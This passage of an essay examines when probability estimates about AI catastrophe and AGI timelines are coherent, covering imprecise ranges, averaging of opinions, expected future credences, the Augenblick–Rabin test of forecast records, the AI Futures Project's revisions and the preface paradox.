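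Some other combinations of numbers from her ranges are inconsistent. For example, the tops of the first two ranges, 90% and 30%, imply an overall chance of at least 27%, which is above her limit of 20%. This shows only that she can't hold both of those numbers along with that limit. Her beliefs aren't contradictory, because giving ranges doesn't commit her to every combination of numbers in them.

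If she narrows the overall range to 2–4%, the three ranges are no longer compatible, because even the lowest values in the first two, 50% and 10%, imply an overall chance of 5%. She could make them compatible again by raising the top of the overall range to 5%, lowering the bottom of the AGI range to 40%, or lowering the bottom of the conditional range to 8%.

Walley, like de Finetti, explained his theory through bets. The bottom of a range is the most the person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the top is the least she would accept for selling one. At prices in between, she need not trade at all. With the narrowed range, a bettor can still take money from her through three trades:

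- She pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040 and catastrophe follows by 2100. She gets her money back if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040.
- She pays 5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if AGI arrives by 2040.
- She sells, for 4 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if catastrophe happens by 2100.

| Outcome | First trade | Second trade | Third trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, catastrophe by 2100 | +90 cents | +5 cents | −96 cents | −1 cent |
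| AGI by 2040, no catastrophe | −10 cents | +5 cents | +4 cents | −1 cent |
| No AGI by 2040, catastrophe by 2100 | 0 | −5 cents | −96 cents | −101 cents |
| No AGI by 2040, no catastrophe | 0 | −5 cents | +4 cents | −1 cent |

Walley says that ranges that pass the basic test "avoid sure loss". He reserves "coherent" for ranges that meet a stricter condition, which is roughly that both ends of each range are possible given the other ranges. Her original ranges fail this condition because the first two rule out an overall chance below 5%. She could change her overall range from 2–20% to 5–20% without giving up anything she believes. She hadn't contradicted herself, only failed to work out everything her ranges implied.

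Wide ranges are also easy to keep compatible. Someone who answers "0 to 100%" to every question will never fail the test, but her answers give no information about what she thinks.

### Two honest estimates from one person

A person can truthfully give two exact figures for P(doom) if one comes from her own arguments and the other is her all-things-considered estimate. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published several such pairs. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned probabilities to eleven claims, each of which would undermine the case for doom if true, and arrived at a P(doom) of 30.63%. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government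 officials seemed unworried. This gave him an all-things-considered estimate of 2.76%.

Robins revised the essay later that month and retitled it with a new figure of 3.38%, based on 37.5% from his own arguments. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, who had drawn up the eleven claims, that he had cut his probability that AI will be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15% because of new research. Their conversation appears in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

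The two figures in each pair don't conflict, but Robins made a mistake in getting from one to the other. He called his multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim, and it multiplies the claim's odds, which are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. Robins multiplied the probability itself. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying by all three factors gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of about 5.1%. If he stood by 37.5% and the three factors, he should have reached that figure instead of 3.38%.

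Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, abandoned this method and two of the three adjustments. His own arguments now gave 42.22%. He averaged that figure with the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, weighting them 40% and 60%, and got 17.42%. He called the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". The rules of probability don't determine how much to defer to other people, so a different weight would have been just as coherent.

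Deferring to others about a conclusion also affects how confident a person can be in the steps that led to it. Suppose that, based on her own arguments, she would put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80% and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then at 50%, which implies a 40% chance of both. All things considered, she puts the chance of both at only 15%. If she still puts AGI by 2040 at 80%, she must lower the chance of catastrophe given AGI by then to 0.15/0.80, or about 19%. She would contradict herself if she gave 15% as her actual credence in both while still giving 80% and 50% as her actual credences in the steps.

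Averaging can also create a conflict between views that were each coherent. Suppose she averages her own figures with those of a more sceptical friend, row by row, giving both equal weight.

| Claim | Her own arguments | Her friend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2040 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| AGI by 2040, followed by catastrophe | 40% | 1% | 20.5% |

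By the chain rule, 50% and 27.5% imply 13.75% for the combination, but the last row gives 20.5%. The problem is in the conditional row. She considers AGI by 2040 four times as likely as her friend does, so her view of what follows if it arrives by then should count for more than his. If she averages only the other two rows and divides 20.5% by 50%, she gets a conditional probability of 41%, and all three figures are consistent.

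### Different events, deadlines and conditions

Some pairs of figures are compatible because they refer to different outcomes. One commenter on Robins's 2025 essay put P(doom) at 20 to 30% but literal human extinction at less than 5%. He explained that doom also includes futures in which people survive, perhaps even with nice lives, but lose power over what happens to them. Another commenter was surprised because he had always taken P(doom) to mean extinction. A reader who made the same assumption would have wrongly concluded that the first commenter's figures contradicted each other.

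The same problem affects Robins's weighted average. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a broader event than extinction. If Robins means extinction, the matching figure lies between 0% and 0.88%, which puts his average between 16.9% and 17.4%. The mismatch makes little difference here, but it could matter a great deal if the superforecasters' figure were high.

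The deadline in a forecast can change when other people report it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses that deadline, but the summary at the top attributes a similar estimate to Anthropic researchers with the deadline "this decade". Anyone who relied on the summary might think that Hubinger would contradict himself by giving 4% to extinction from AI by 2030. Under the wording in the body, he would contradict himself by giving 4% to extinction from AI by 2100 but not by 2030, since only 2100 is later than his deadline.

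The survey question about good and bad outcomes told respondents to assume that the machines will exist. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance under that assumption could give extinction from AI a 6% chance without it and not contradict herself. She might think that no other AI could cause extinction and that there is a 60% chance that anyone will ever build such machines.

### Ignorance and low probability

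Some people argue that nobody can know what advanced AI will do, so it will be fine. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. Not knowing what AI will do doesn't favour a good outcome over a bad one, so it supports neither "it will be fine" nor "we are doomed". "It will be fine" is a confident forecast that implies a very low credence in catastrophe, and it needs its own reasons.

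A person who says "nobody can know" whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but gives it a 1% chance, isn't strictly contradicting herself. She might only mean that nobody can be certain, and she isn't certain either. Her statements conflict if she also believes that people shouldn't be confident about a question nobody can answer. If she uses this premise to dismiss a P(doom) of 90%, she can't consistently exempt her own 1%, unless she has some other reason for the low figure.

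There may well be such a reason. It is sensible to give an alien invasion next year a tiny probability, even though nobody can rule it out, because there is no sign of aliens and no invasion in recorded history. Robins reasoned similarly in 2025 when he lowered his estimate because earlier predictions of doom had failed. He withdrew this argument in 2026, partly because nobody would be around to notice if one of those predictions had come true. Both his argument and his reply to it rely on evidence rather than on ignorance alone.

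Not knowing what will happen doesn't justify giving every outcome a 50% chance. A person might say "fifty-fifty" when asked separately whether AI will greatly benefit humanity, whether it will cause a catastrophe, and whether it will do neither. Only one of these can happen, so her answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 150%.

A more careful response to uncertainty is to spread credences more widely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander leaves room for advanced AI arriving after 2045, partly because there is some chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

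### Measuring ignorance separately

A single probability doesn't show how much a person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends two further measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

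Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Her Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because she knows of one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. If she had to estimate the probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. All three numbers are correct answers to different questions.

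The negation rule doesn't apply to Belief. A person can have 5% Belief that AI will cause a catastrophe and 30% Belief that it won't, with the remaining 65% representing ignorance. As credences, 5% and 30% would be incoherent because they don't add up to 100%. Lohn warns that experts sometimes use the vocabulary of probability when they mean Belief, so an interviewer who hears "I'm 5% sure it will happen" and "I'm 30% sure it won't" should ask what the speaker means. However, 60% Belief in each would still be a contradiction, because the two can't total more than 100%.

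Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities might agree about part of the evidence. In one study, a sceptical group gave an existential catastrophe from AI a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned group gave it 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might have had a Belief of 49.95% that there would be no catastrophe, and the concerned group only 0.15%. Lohn gets the probabilities by dividing the Belief in catastrophe by the sum of the two Beliefs, so when ignorance is high, small changes in Belief can change the probability a lot. If the concerned group's Belief in catastrophe rose from 0.05% to 0.15%, its probability would double from 25% to 50%.

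Combining opinions is even harder. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. These two measures make a person's ignorance easier to describe, but their values are still expert guesses.

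### Whether guesses can contradict each other

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are not good enough to guide governments. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Without records or a theory, a forecaster has only her own judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

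A forecaster's past record doesn't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, so any estimate that allows for that chance must include some guesswork.

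Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who thinks it that powerful may reasonably fear a change for the worse. A high P(doom) may also lead people to take up forecasting. This suspicion is consistent with their refusal to trust any particular figure, since a person can have reason to think a group is biased without knowing the right answer. Even if the estimates are too high, the risk is not necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of such estimates in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic activity.

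Their objection is about whether the figures have good support, and even wild guesses can contradict each other. If a person guesses 10% for extinction from AI by 2050 and 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, at least one guess must change. But the size of the gap matters more when the numbers are rough. If she had said "about 5%" and "about 4%", she might have meant "around one in twenty" both times.

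Guesses in words work the same way. "A small chance" and "a real possibility" can both describe 10%, so a person can use both phrases about the same event without contradiction. Vague statements contradict each other when no ordinary reading makes them consistent. For example, "extinction from AI by 2050 is likely" contradicts "extinction from AI by 2100 is very unlikely", although neither contains a number.

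Some conflicts between vague statements only appear after a calculation. Grace and colleagues used "even chance" to mean 40 to 60%. Suppose a person says there is an even chance, in this sense, of AGI by 2040, and an even chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2040. She also says that catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely overall, meaning less than 10%. At their lowest, her first two statements imply an overall chance of at least 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, so she has contradicted herself although she never gave an exact figure.

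## Changes of mind that are coherent, and those that are not

A person who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% last year and puts it at 20% today has changed her mind without contradicting herself. But her current estimate can conflict with what she now expects to think later. For example, someone who says "I'm at 2%, but I'll probably be at 10% once I see the next models" holds both views now.

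### The average of future credences

Suppose a person who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is waiting for a new AI model. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the model will do original research without help. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 22% if it does and 6% if it doesn't. These figures obey the weighted-average rule, since 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. If she adopts whichever figure applies once she has seen the model, her credence will become either 22% or 6%. The average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, therefore equals her current credence. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

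A person can't coherently expect to become more worried whatever happens. If an impressive model would raise her estimate of the risk, an unimpressive one must lower it. Suppose she says that public warnings from AI companies would move her from 10% to 15%, because the companies know the danger, and that silence would also move her to 15%, because they would be hiding it. She knows the companies will either warn or stay silent, so her estimate should already be 15%.

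The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule in 1984, which he called reflection. It requires that if a person supposes she will later have a particular credence in a claim, her present credence on that supposition should be the same. For example, supposing that next year she will put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, she should put it at 30% now, on that supposition. Her actual credence today should therefore equal the credence she expects, on average, to have next year. The rule assumes that she trusts her later judgement, and in some cases she shouldn't.

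### How far a credence can be expected to rise

The average limits how likely a large increase can be. Let p be a person's credence now, and let q be the chance she gives to it reaching at least k times p. Her credence averages at least kp in the futures where that happens and at least 0 in the rest, so the overall average is at least q × kp. Since that average must equal p, q can be at most 1/k. She should therefore give at most a 50% chance to her credence doubling and at most a 10% chance to it rising tenfold.

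The limit covers reaching that level at any time, even if her credence falls again afterwards. If she froze her credence the first time it reached kp, the frozen credences would still average p, because every revision before then leaves the average unchanged. The same calculation therefore applies. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, mention the extreme case of someone who gives an event a 5% chance and later becomes certain of it, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

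For the person who is at 2% but will "probably" be at 10%, k is 5, so her chance of reaching 10% is at most 20%, and it is that high only if her credence would otherwise fall to zero. If the most reassuring models would still leave her at 1%, the chance is at most one in nine, or about 11%. If "probably" means more than half, she can make the statement coherent by raising her present figure above 5%, expecting to reach less than 4% instead of 10%, or dropping "probably".

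Her statement is a conflict given a premise rather than a strict contradiction, because it is inconsistent only if 10% would be a reasonable response to what she will have seen. If she expects the next models to frighten her into overestimating the danger, she can consistently predict the jump to 10% and stay at 2% now.

The limit is tightest for people with extreme views. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% must be at least 99% sure that her estimate will never reach 1%. Someone who puts it at 99% gives a 1% chance to there being no catastrophe, so she can give at most a 10% chance to her estimate ever dropping to 90% or below.

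People often break the limit when they say what would change their minds. A sceptic might put extinction from AI at 0.5% and add that she would go to 10% if several national academies of science called it a serious danger. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will do so within five years, those futures alone contribute 0.30 × 10%, or 3%, to the average of her possible future estimates. She should either raise her current estimate to at least 3% or admit that the academies would not move her all the way to 10%.

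A large change in the past is weaker evidence of a fault. Someone who said 1% in 2022 and says 10% now should have given that change at most a one in ten chance in 2022, and things that unlikely do happen. The 1% may also have been a poor estimate when she made it, in which case she should say so. She would be wrong to hold her present figure down to make her record look consistent.

### Changes with a predictable direction

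A person can predict which way her credence will probably move without breaking the rule about averages. Suppose she gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century, and gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance if it does and no chance otherwise. Her credence in catastrophe is 0.90 × 5%, or 4.5%. Once she learns whether AGI has arrived, that credence will either rise to 5% or fall to 0. She gives the rise a 90% chance, so she can say "I will probably become more worried" without contradicting herself. The average stays at 4.5% because the likely rise is only half a point, while the unlikely fall is four and a half points.

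She can't coherently add that she will probably be at 20% when AGI arrives. Her credence on its arrival has to average 5% across the futures with AGI, so she can give at most a one in four chance to being at 20% then. If AGI arrived much as she had expected and she found herself at 20%, her earlier 5% would not have reflected how dangerous she really thought it was. She should expect to become less worried after AGI arrives, since she gives a 95% chance to no catastrophe happening. Her credence is therefore most likely to rise a little and then fall to zero.

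A coherent credence can even rise several times in a row. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election only if he makes no gaffe before the vote. If he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of the three remaining weeks, an observer should give him a 12.5% chance of winning. That rises to 25%, 50% and then 100% as each week passes without a gaffe. At each step, a fall to zero was just as likely as the rise. In the same way, someone who expects AI progress to stall, but isn't sure, might grow more worried every year that progress continues.

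### A test for a record of forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin devised a way to test a series of forecasts of the same event without judging the evidence behind them. Their test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is highest, at 0.25, when the credence is 50%, and zero at 0% or 100%. If a person revises coherently, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Loosely, someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

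The result follows from the rule about averages. If a credence moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a person's credence that both will land heads, which starts at 0.25. If the first lands tails, her credence drops to 0 and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875. This equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is gone once she has seen both coins.

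Suppose someone's P(doom) over five interviews runs 10%, 30%, 10%, 40%, 10%. The movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.26. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so these large changes of mind have brought her no closer to an answer.

One such path is only weak evidence of incoherence, because the two quantities have to match only on average. A coherent person may receive alarming news, then reassuring news, and then the same again. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single series that starts at 10% and continues until the answer is known. Their simplest method gives a cutoff of 1.8, which a coherent person has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, and a more refined method lowers it to 1.64. Each swing between 10% and 40% adds 0.09, so it would take 19 swings to pass 1.64. These cutoffs are cautious, since they allow for the most erratic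 evidence possible. Too little movement is even harder to detect in one series, because a coherent person can approach certainty in many tiny steps. An observer of the politician would do this if the politician had hundreds of days left and a very small chance of a gaffe on each.

Expecting such swings is much harder to defend. A person at 10% can coherently give herself at most a one in four chance of reaching 40%. From 40%, she can give herself at most a two in three chance of returning to 10%, because her credence in no catastrophe would have to rise from 60% to 90%. One round trip therefore has at most a one in six chance, and two have at most a one in 36 chance. Someone who says "I'll be up and down between 10% and 40% all year" is predicting something she should consider very unlikely, unless she attributes the swings to mood.

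The test is far more informative when applied to many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, a gap too large to attribute to chance, and 64% of the forecasters showed excess movement. Excess movement seemed to be a lasting trait, since people who showed it in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second. Careless reporting was an unlikely explanation, because the errors would need to be implausibly large. For comparison, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

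Augenblick and Rabin would expect excess movement from people who overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. People who underreact or cling to their first opinion would usually move too little. The same person may make both kinds of error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news daily sees mostly weak evidence, so if the finding applies to her, her P(doom) will probably move too often.

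Someone who revises their beliefs correctly under a mistaken theory of AI will pass the test, and so will someone who never hears about an important result. The test also can't detect errors in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have published an unusually full record of their changes of mind. They are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI development speeds up dramatically in 2027. They have since forecast when there will be an automated coder, which they define as AI that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software engineering. In April 2026, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median (the date by which he thinks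 there is a 50% chance it will have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had been moving the other way. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 that April and December 2030 in January 2026. Several newspapers reported the delay by comparing a later median with the scenario's dates, which showed the year he had thought most likely. A person's median and most likely year can differ even when her views haven't changed. Someone who gives an event 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but her median falls in 2029. The scenario had also taken a long time to write. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP,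 2026), Lifland explained that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started work on it.

None of these revisions is incoherent in itself, and the dates alone can't show that the series is. The rule about averages applies to probabilities, not medians. Suppose a person gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, so her median is 2030. She expects news next year that has a 70% chance of lowering the 60% to 45% and a 30% chance of raising it to 95%. The average is still 60%, but there is a 70% chance that her median will move to 2060. The rule does apply to her average date, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that even a wildly swinging series of averages could be very likely for a coherent person. Judging whether the swings are too large requires knowing how uncertain she was about the date.

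The AI Futures Project applied the same idea to its own forecasts when a reader asked whether another year of data should make them less uncertain. It replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. For example, if progress looked slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August 2026 revision, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed the question. A critic comparing the dates across revisions must first separate what the forecasters learned from what they redefined. The April and August revisions together made at least six kinds of change. Several concern the time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of the length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a person.

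| Change | Month | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|---|
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | April | New evidence |
| A switch to METR's newer version of the time-horizon measure | April | A new measuring method |
| Time horizon now doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), not 5.5 | April | New evidence and a fresh analysis of older data |
| Time horizon needed for an automated coder cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo) | April | A new judgement, prompted by Claude Opus 4.6 |
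| Forecasts also based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding | August | New forecasting methods |
| Forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible | August | A new question |

When Kokotajlo cut the figure from three years to one, he kept the same definition of an automated coder. He changed his mind about how capable AI must be, on METR's measure, to meet it.

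The last change in the table does affect what the dates mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that they had previously been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for events such as government action to slow AI. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors assumed they did not. Suppose a forecaster thinks an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall figure is 0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 10%, or 38%. If she published 38% in April and 50% in August, readers might think she had become more confident, although she had only switched to a forecast that assumes no slowdown.

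Milestones with similar names cause the same trouble. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, and in April 2026 his median for an automated coder was mid-2030. A superhuman coder is somewhat more demanding, so the similar dates don't show that his forecast stayed the same. If any superhuman coder would also count as an automated coder, his April 2026 median for a superhuman coder could not have been earlier than mid-2030. The longer record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians also mixes events. Its November 2020 entry is for a "point of no return", and its November 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs.

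People also revise forecasts without learning anything new. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum LessWrong, one person first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after "thinking more carefully" and moved to slightly later dates. The rule about averages assumes that a person has already worked out everything her evidence implies. Nobody has done that, so these revisions are often improvements. But if she can already predict which way more thought would move her forecast, she has a reason to move it now.

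### Whether coherence over time is required

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's credences at different times have to fit together. The main argument for this requirement extends the Dutch book argument to bets placed at different times. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Take the person who gives the new model a 25% chance of doing original research and puts catastrophe at 22% if it does. Suppose she will in fact jump to 40% if it does, and a bettor knows this. Today the bettor pays her 22 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and agrees to cancel the sale if the model doesn't do original research. He also sells her, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays 4 cents if it does. Both prices seem fair to her. If the model does original research, she will be at 40% and will pay 40 cents to buy back the first ticket. She loses 18 cents on that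 ticket and gains 3 cents on the second, so she is down 15 cents whether or not a catastrophe follows. If the model doesn't, she loses 1 cent.

Critics reply that the same trick works on two people. If a husband puts catastrophe at 10% and his wife puts it at 40%, a bettor can buy a $1 ticket from him for 10 cents, sell her an identical one for 40 cents, and take 30 cents from the couple for certain. They disagree, but that doesn't make either of them irrational. A sure loss indicates a fault only if the two sets of credences ought to agree, and the dispute is over whether one person's credences at two times ought to.

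Brian Hedden argued in 2015 that changing a credence without new evidence isn't irrational in itself. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what a person ought to believe at a given time depends only on her state of mind then, including her evidence. She is no more bound by her own past credences than by a stranger's. If she goes to bed with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe and wakes up with 40%, having learned nothing, she isn't irrational merely because her credence changed. If she has gone wrong, it is because 40% doesn't fit her evidence this morning or 10% didn't fit it last night. One objection is that a person who did this regularly could never finish anything. She might resign to work on AI safety and ask for her old job back the next day. Hedden's side can answer that stable opinions are useful for this reason but not rationally required.

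The limit on expected increases holds whichever side of this argument is right. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks she will probably have good grounds for 10% holds both views today, so the weighted-average rule for a single moment is enough to show that they conflict.

Both sides can also agree that a person should sometimes ignore what she expects to think later. The philosopher William Talbott gave the example of a person who is certain she had spaghetti for dinner tonight. She knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and will put the chance that she ate spaghetti on this date at perhaps 10%, because that is how often she eats it. Reflection would require her to doubt tonight that she had spaghetti. Likewise, a researcher who has studied an AI system's failures closely may expect to forget the details and worry less, but that gives her no reason to worry less now.

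Reflection also fails when a person expects something other than evidence to change her mind. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and expects to put it at 5% after two years at an AI company. She can stay at 20% if she thinks cheerful colleagues and a good salary will change her mind, but she should already be lower if she expects her colleagues to show her sound evidence that the risk is small.

Extinction creates a special problem because it would leave nobody to hold a credence. A person who gives human extinction by 2050 a 10% chance knows that if she is alive in 2051, she will put that chance at zero. She should still put it at 10% now, because the average over her possible futures has to include those in which she is dead.

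## Conflicts between claims stated in words, and between beliefs and conduct

Most people who discuss AI never give a percentage. They say that human-level AI will probably come soon, or that it will never come. A person who is certain of two claims that cannot both be true has contradicted herself. But few people are certain of what they say about AI, and someone can think that several claims are each probably true while knowing that they cannot all be true. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many claims there are and how confident she is in each.

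### How confident a person can be in incompatible claims

If n claims cannot all be true, a person's credences in them should add up to at most n − 1. The sum of her credences is the number of claims she should expect to be true on average, and that average can't exceed n − 1, the most that can be true together.

The probabilities of two claims that can't both be true can add up to at most 100%, so someone who calls both "likely", meaning 60% each, exceeds the limit. For five claims that can't all be true, the limit is 400%. Suppose someone says of each of four AI companies that it won't have a serious accident by 2030, and also says that at least one of the four will. These five claims can't all be true, but she can give each of them 75%, for a total of 375%. For example, she might put the chance of an accident at exactly one company at 50%, at exactly two at 25%, and at none at 25%. The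 chance of at least one accident is then 75%, and if she thinks the companies are equally safe, each has a 75% chance of avoiding one.

If she raised all five credences to 85%, they would total 425%, which is too high. If four companies each have a 15% chance of an accident, the chance that at least one of them has an accident is at most 60%, but she would be putting it at 85%.

The limit follows from a theorem about valid arguments that the philosopher Ernest Adams used as the basis for a logic of uncertain reasoning. If a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. Patrick Suppes proved the theorem in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), but Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits Adams with first recognising why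 it matters. Claims that can't all be true logically imply a contradiction, which has an uncertainty of 1, so their own uncertainties must add up to at least 1.

A critic who uses this test should first drop any claim that plays no part in the conflict. Two incompatible claims at 60% each and three unrelated ones at 90% each add up to 390%, which is within the 400% limit for five claims, although the first two add up to 120% and fail by themselves. The critic should also check that the claims really are incompatible. If Mary scores higher than John on an exam, and John scores higher than Sue, Mary must have scored higher than Sue. Edgington points out that tennis is different, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. The same difference applies to three AI systems, depending on whether they are compared by their scores on one exam or by games against each other.

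Claims containing "if" need a stricter test than adding up their probabilities. Suppose a person gives 75% to each of five claims: AGI will arrive by 2040; if it does, some company will lose control of it; if that happens, it will seek power; if it seeks power, it will succeed; and no AI will ever take power. The total of 375% is within the 400% limit for five claims that can't all be true. But if her probabilities for the "if" claims are conditional, as they normally are, the chain rule lets us multiply the first four, which gives AI a 32% chance of taking power. She can therefore give at most 68% to the claim that no AI ever will.

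### The preface paradox

An author writes a book about AI and believes every statement in it, but says in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. Her statements and the preface can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

Suppose the book makes 300 claims. She is 99% sure of each one and 95% sure that at least one is wrong. Including the preface, that makes 301 claims that can't all be true, so to be consistent, her credences must add up to no more than 300. They add up to 297.95. She expects about three mistakes but doesn't know where they are. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that the book has none is about 5%, which matches her 95%.

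A person who is 95% sure that at least one of her 300 claims is wrong would contradict herself if she were also 99.9% sure of each claim. Her confidence in each claim would imply that the chance of at least one mistake is at most 300 × 0.1%, or 30%.

The paradox is harder for people who think of belief as all or nothing. They usually accept that someone who believes each of two claims may believe both together. Edgington replies that combining two claims adds only a little uncertainty, but that the uncertainty builds up with repetition. Adams and Levine make a related point about lotteries, where each ticket will almost certainly lose although one must win. Highly probable premises can lead to a conclusion with no chance of being true only if there are many of them.

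Showing that twenty statements from a long interview can't all be true is very weak evidence that the speaker contradicts herself, because she could consistently be 95% confident in each one. Two incompatible statements are much stronger evidence, because she can't consistently be more than 50% confident in both.

### The numbers behind "likely" and "unlikely"

Some organisations assign numbers to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, "unlikely" meant 10 to 40%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for 66% or more and "unlikely" for 33% or less. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55 to 80% and "unlikely" for 20 to 45%.

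Both scales that define "likely" set it above 50%, so two claims that can't both be true can't both be likely. Three claims that can't all be true can each be likely, but only just on the IPCC's scale, because their probabilities can add up to at most 200% and three times 66% is 198%. On all three scales, a claim and its negation can't both be unlikely, because their probabilities would add up to at most 90% and they must add up to 100%. Someone who says "AGI is unlikely by 2040, but it's unlikely to take longer than that" therefore contradicts herself on all three scales.

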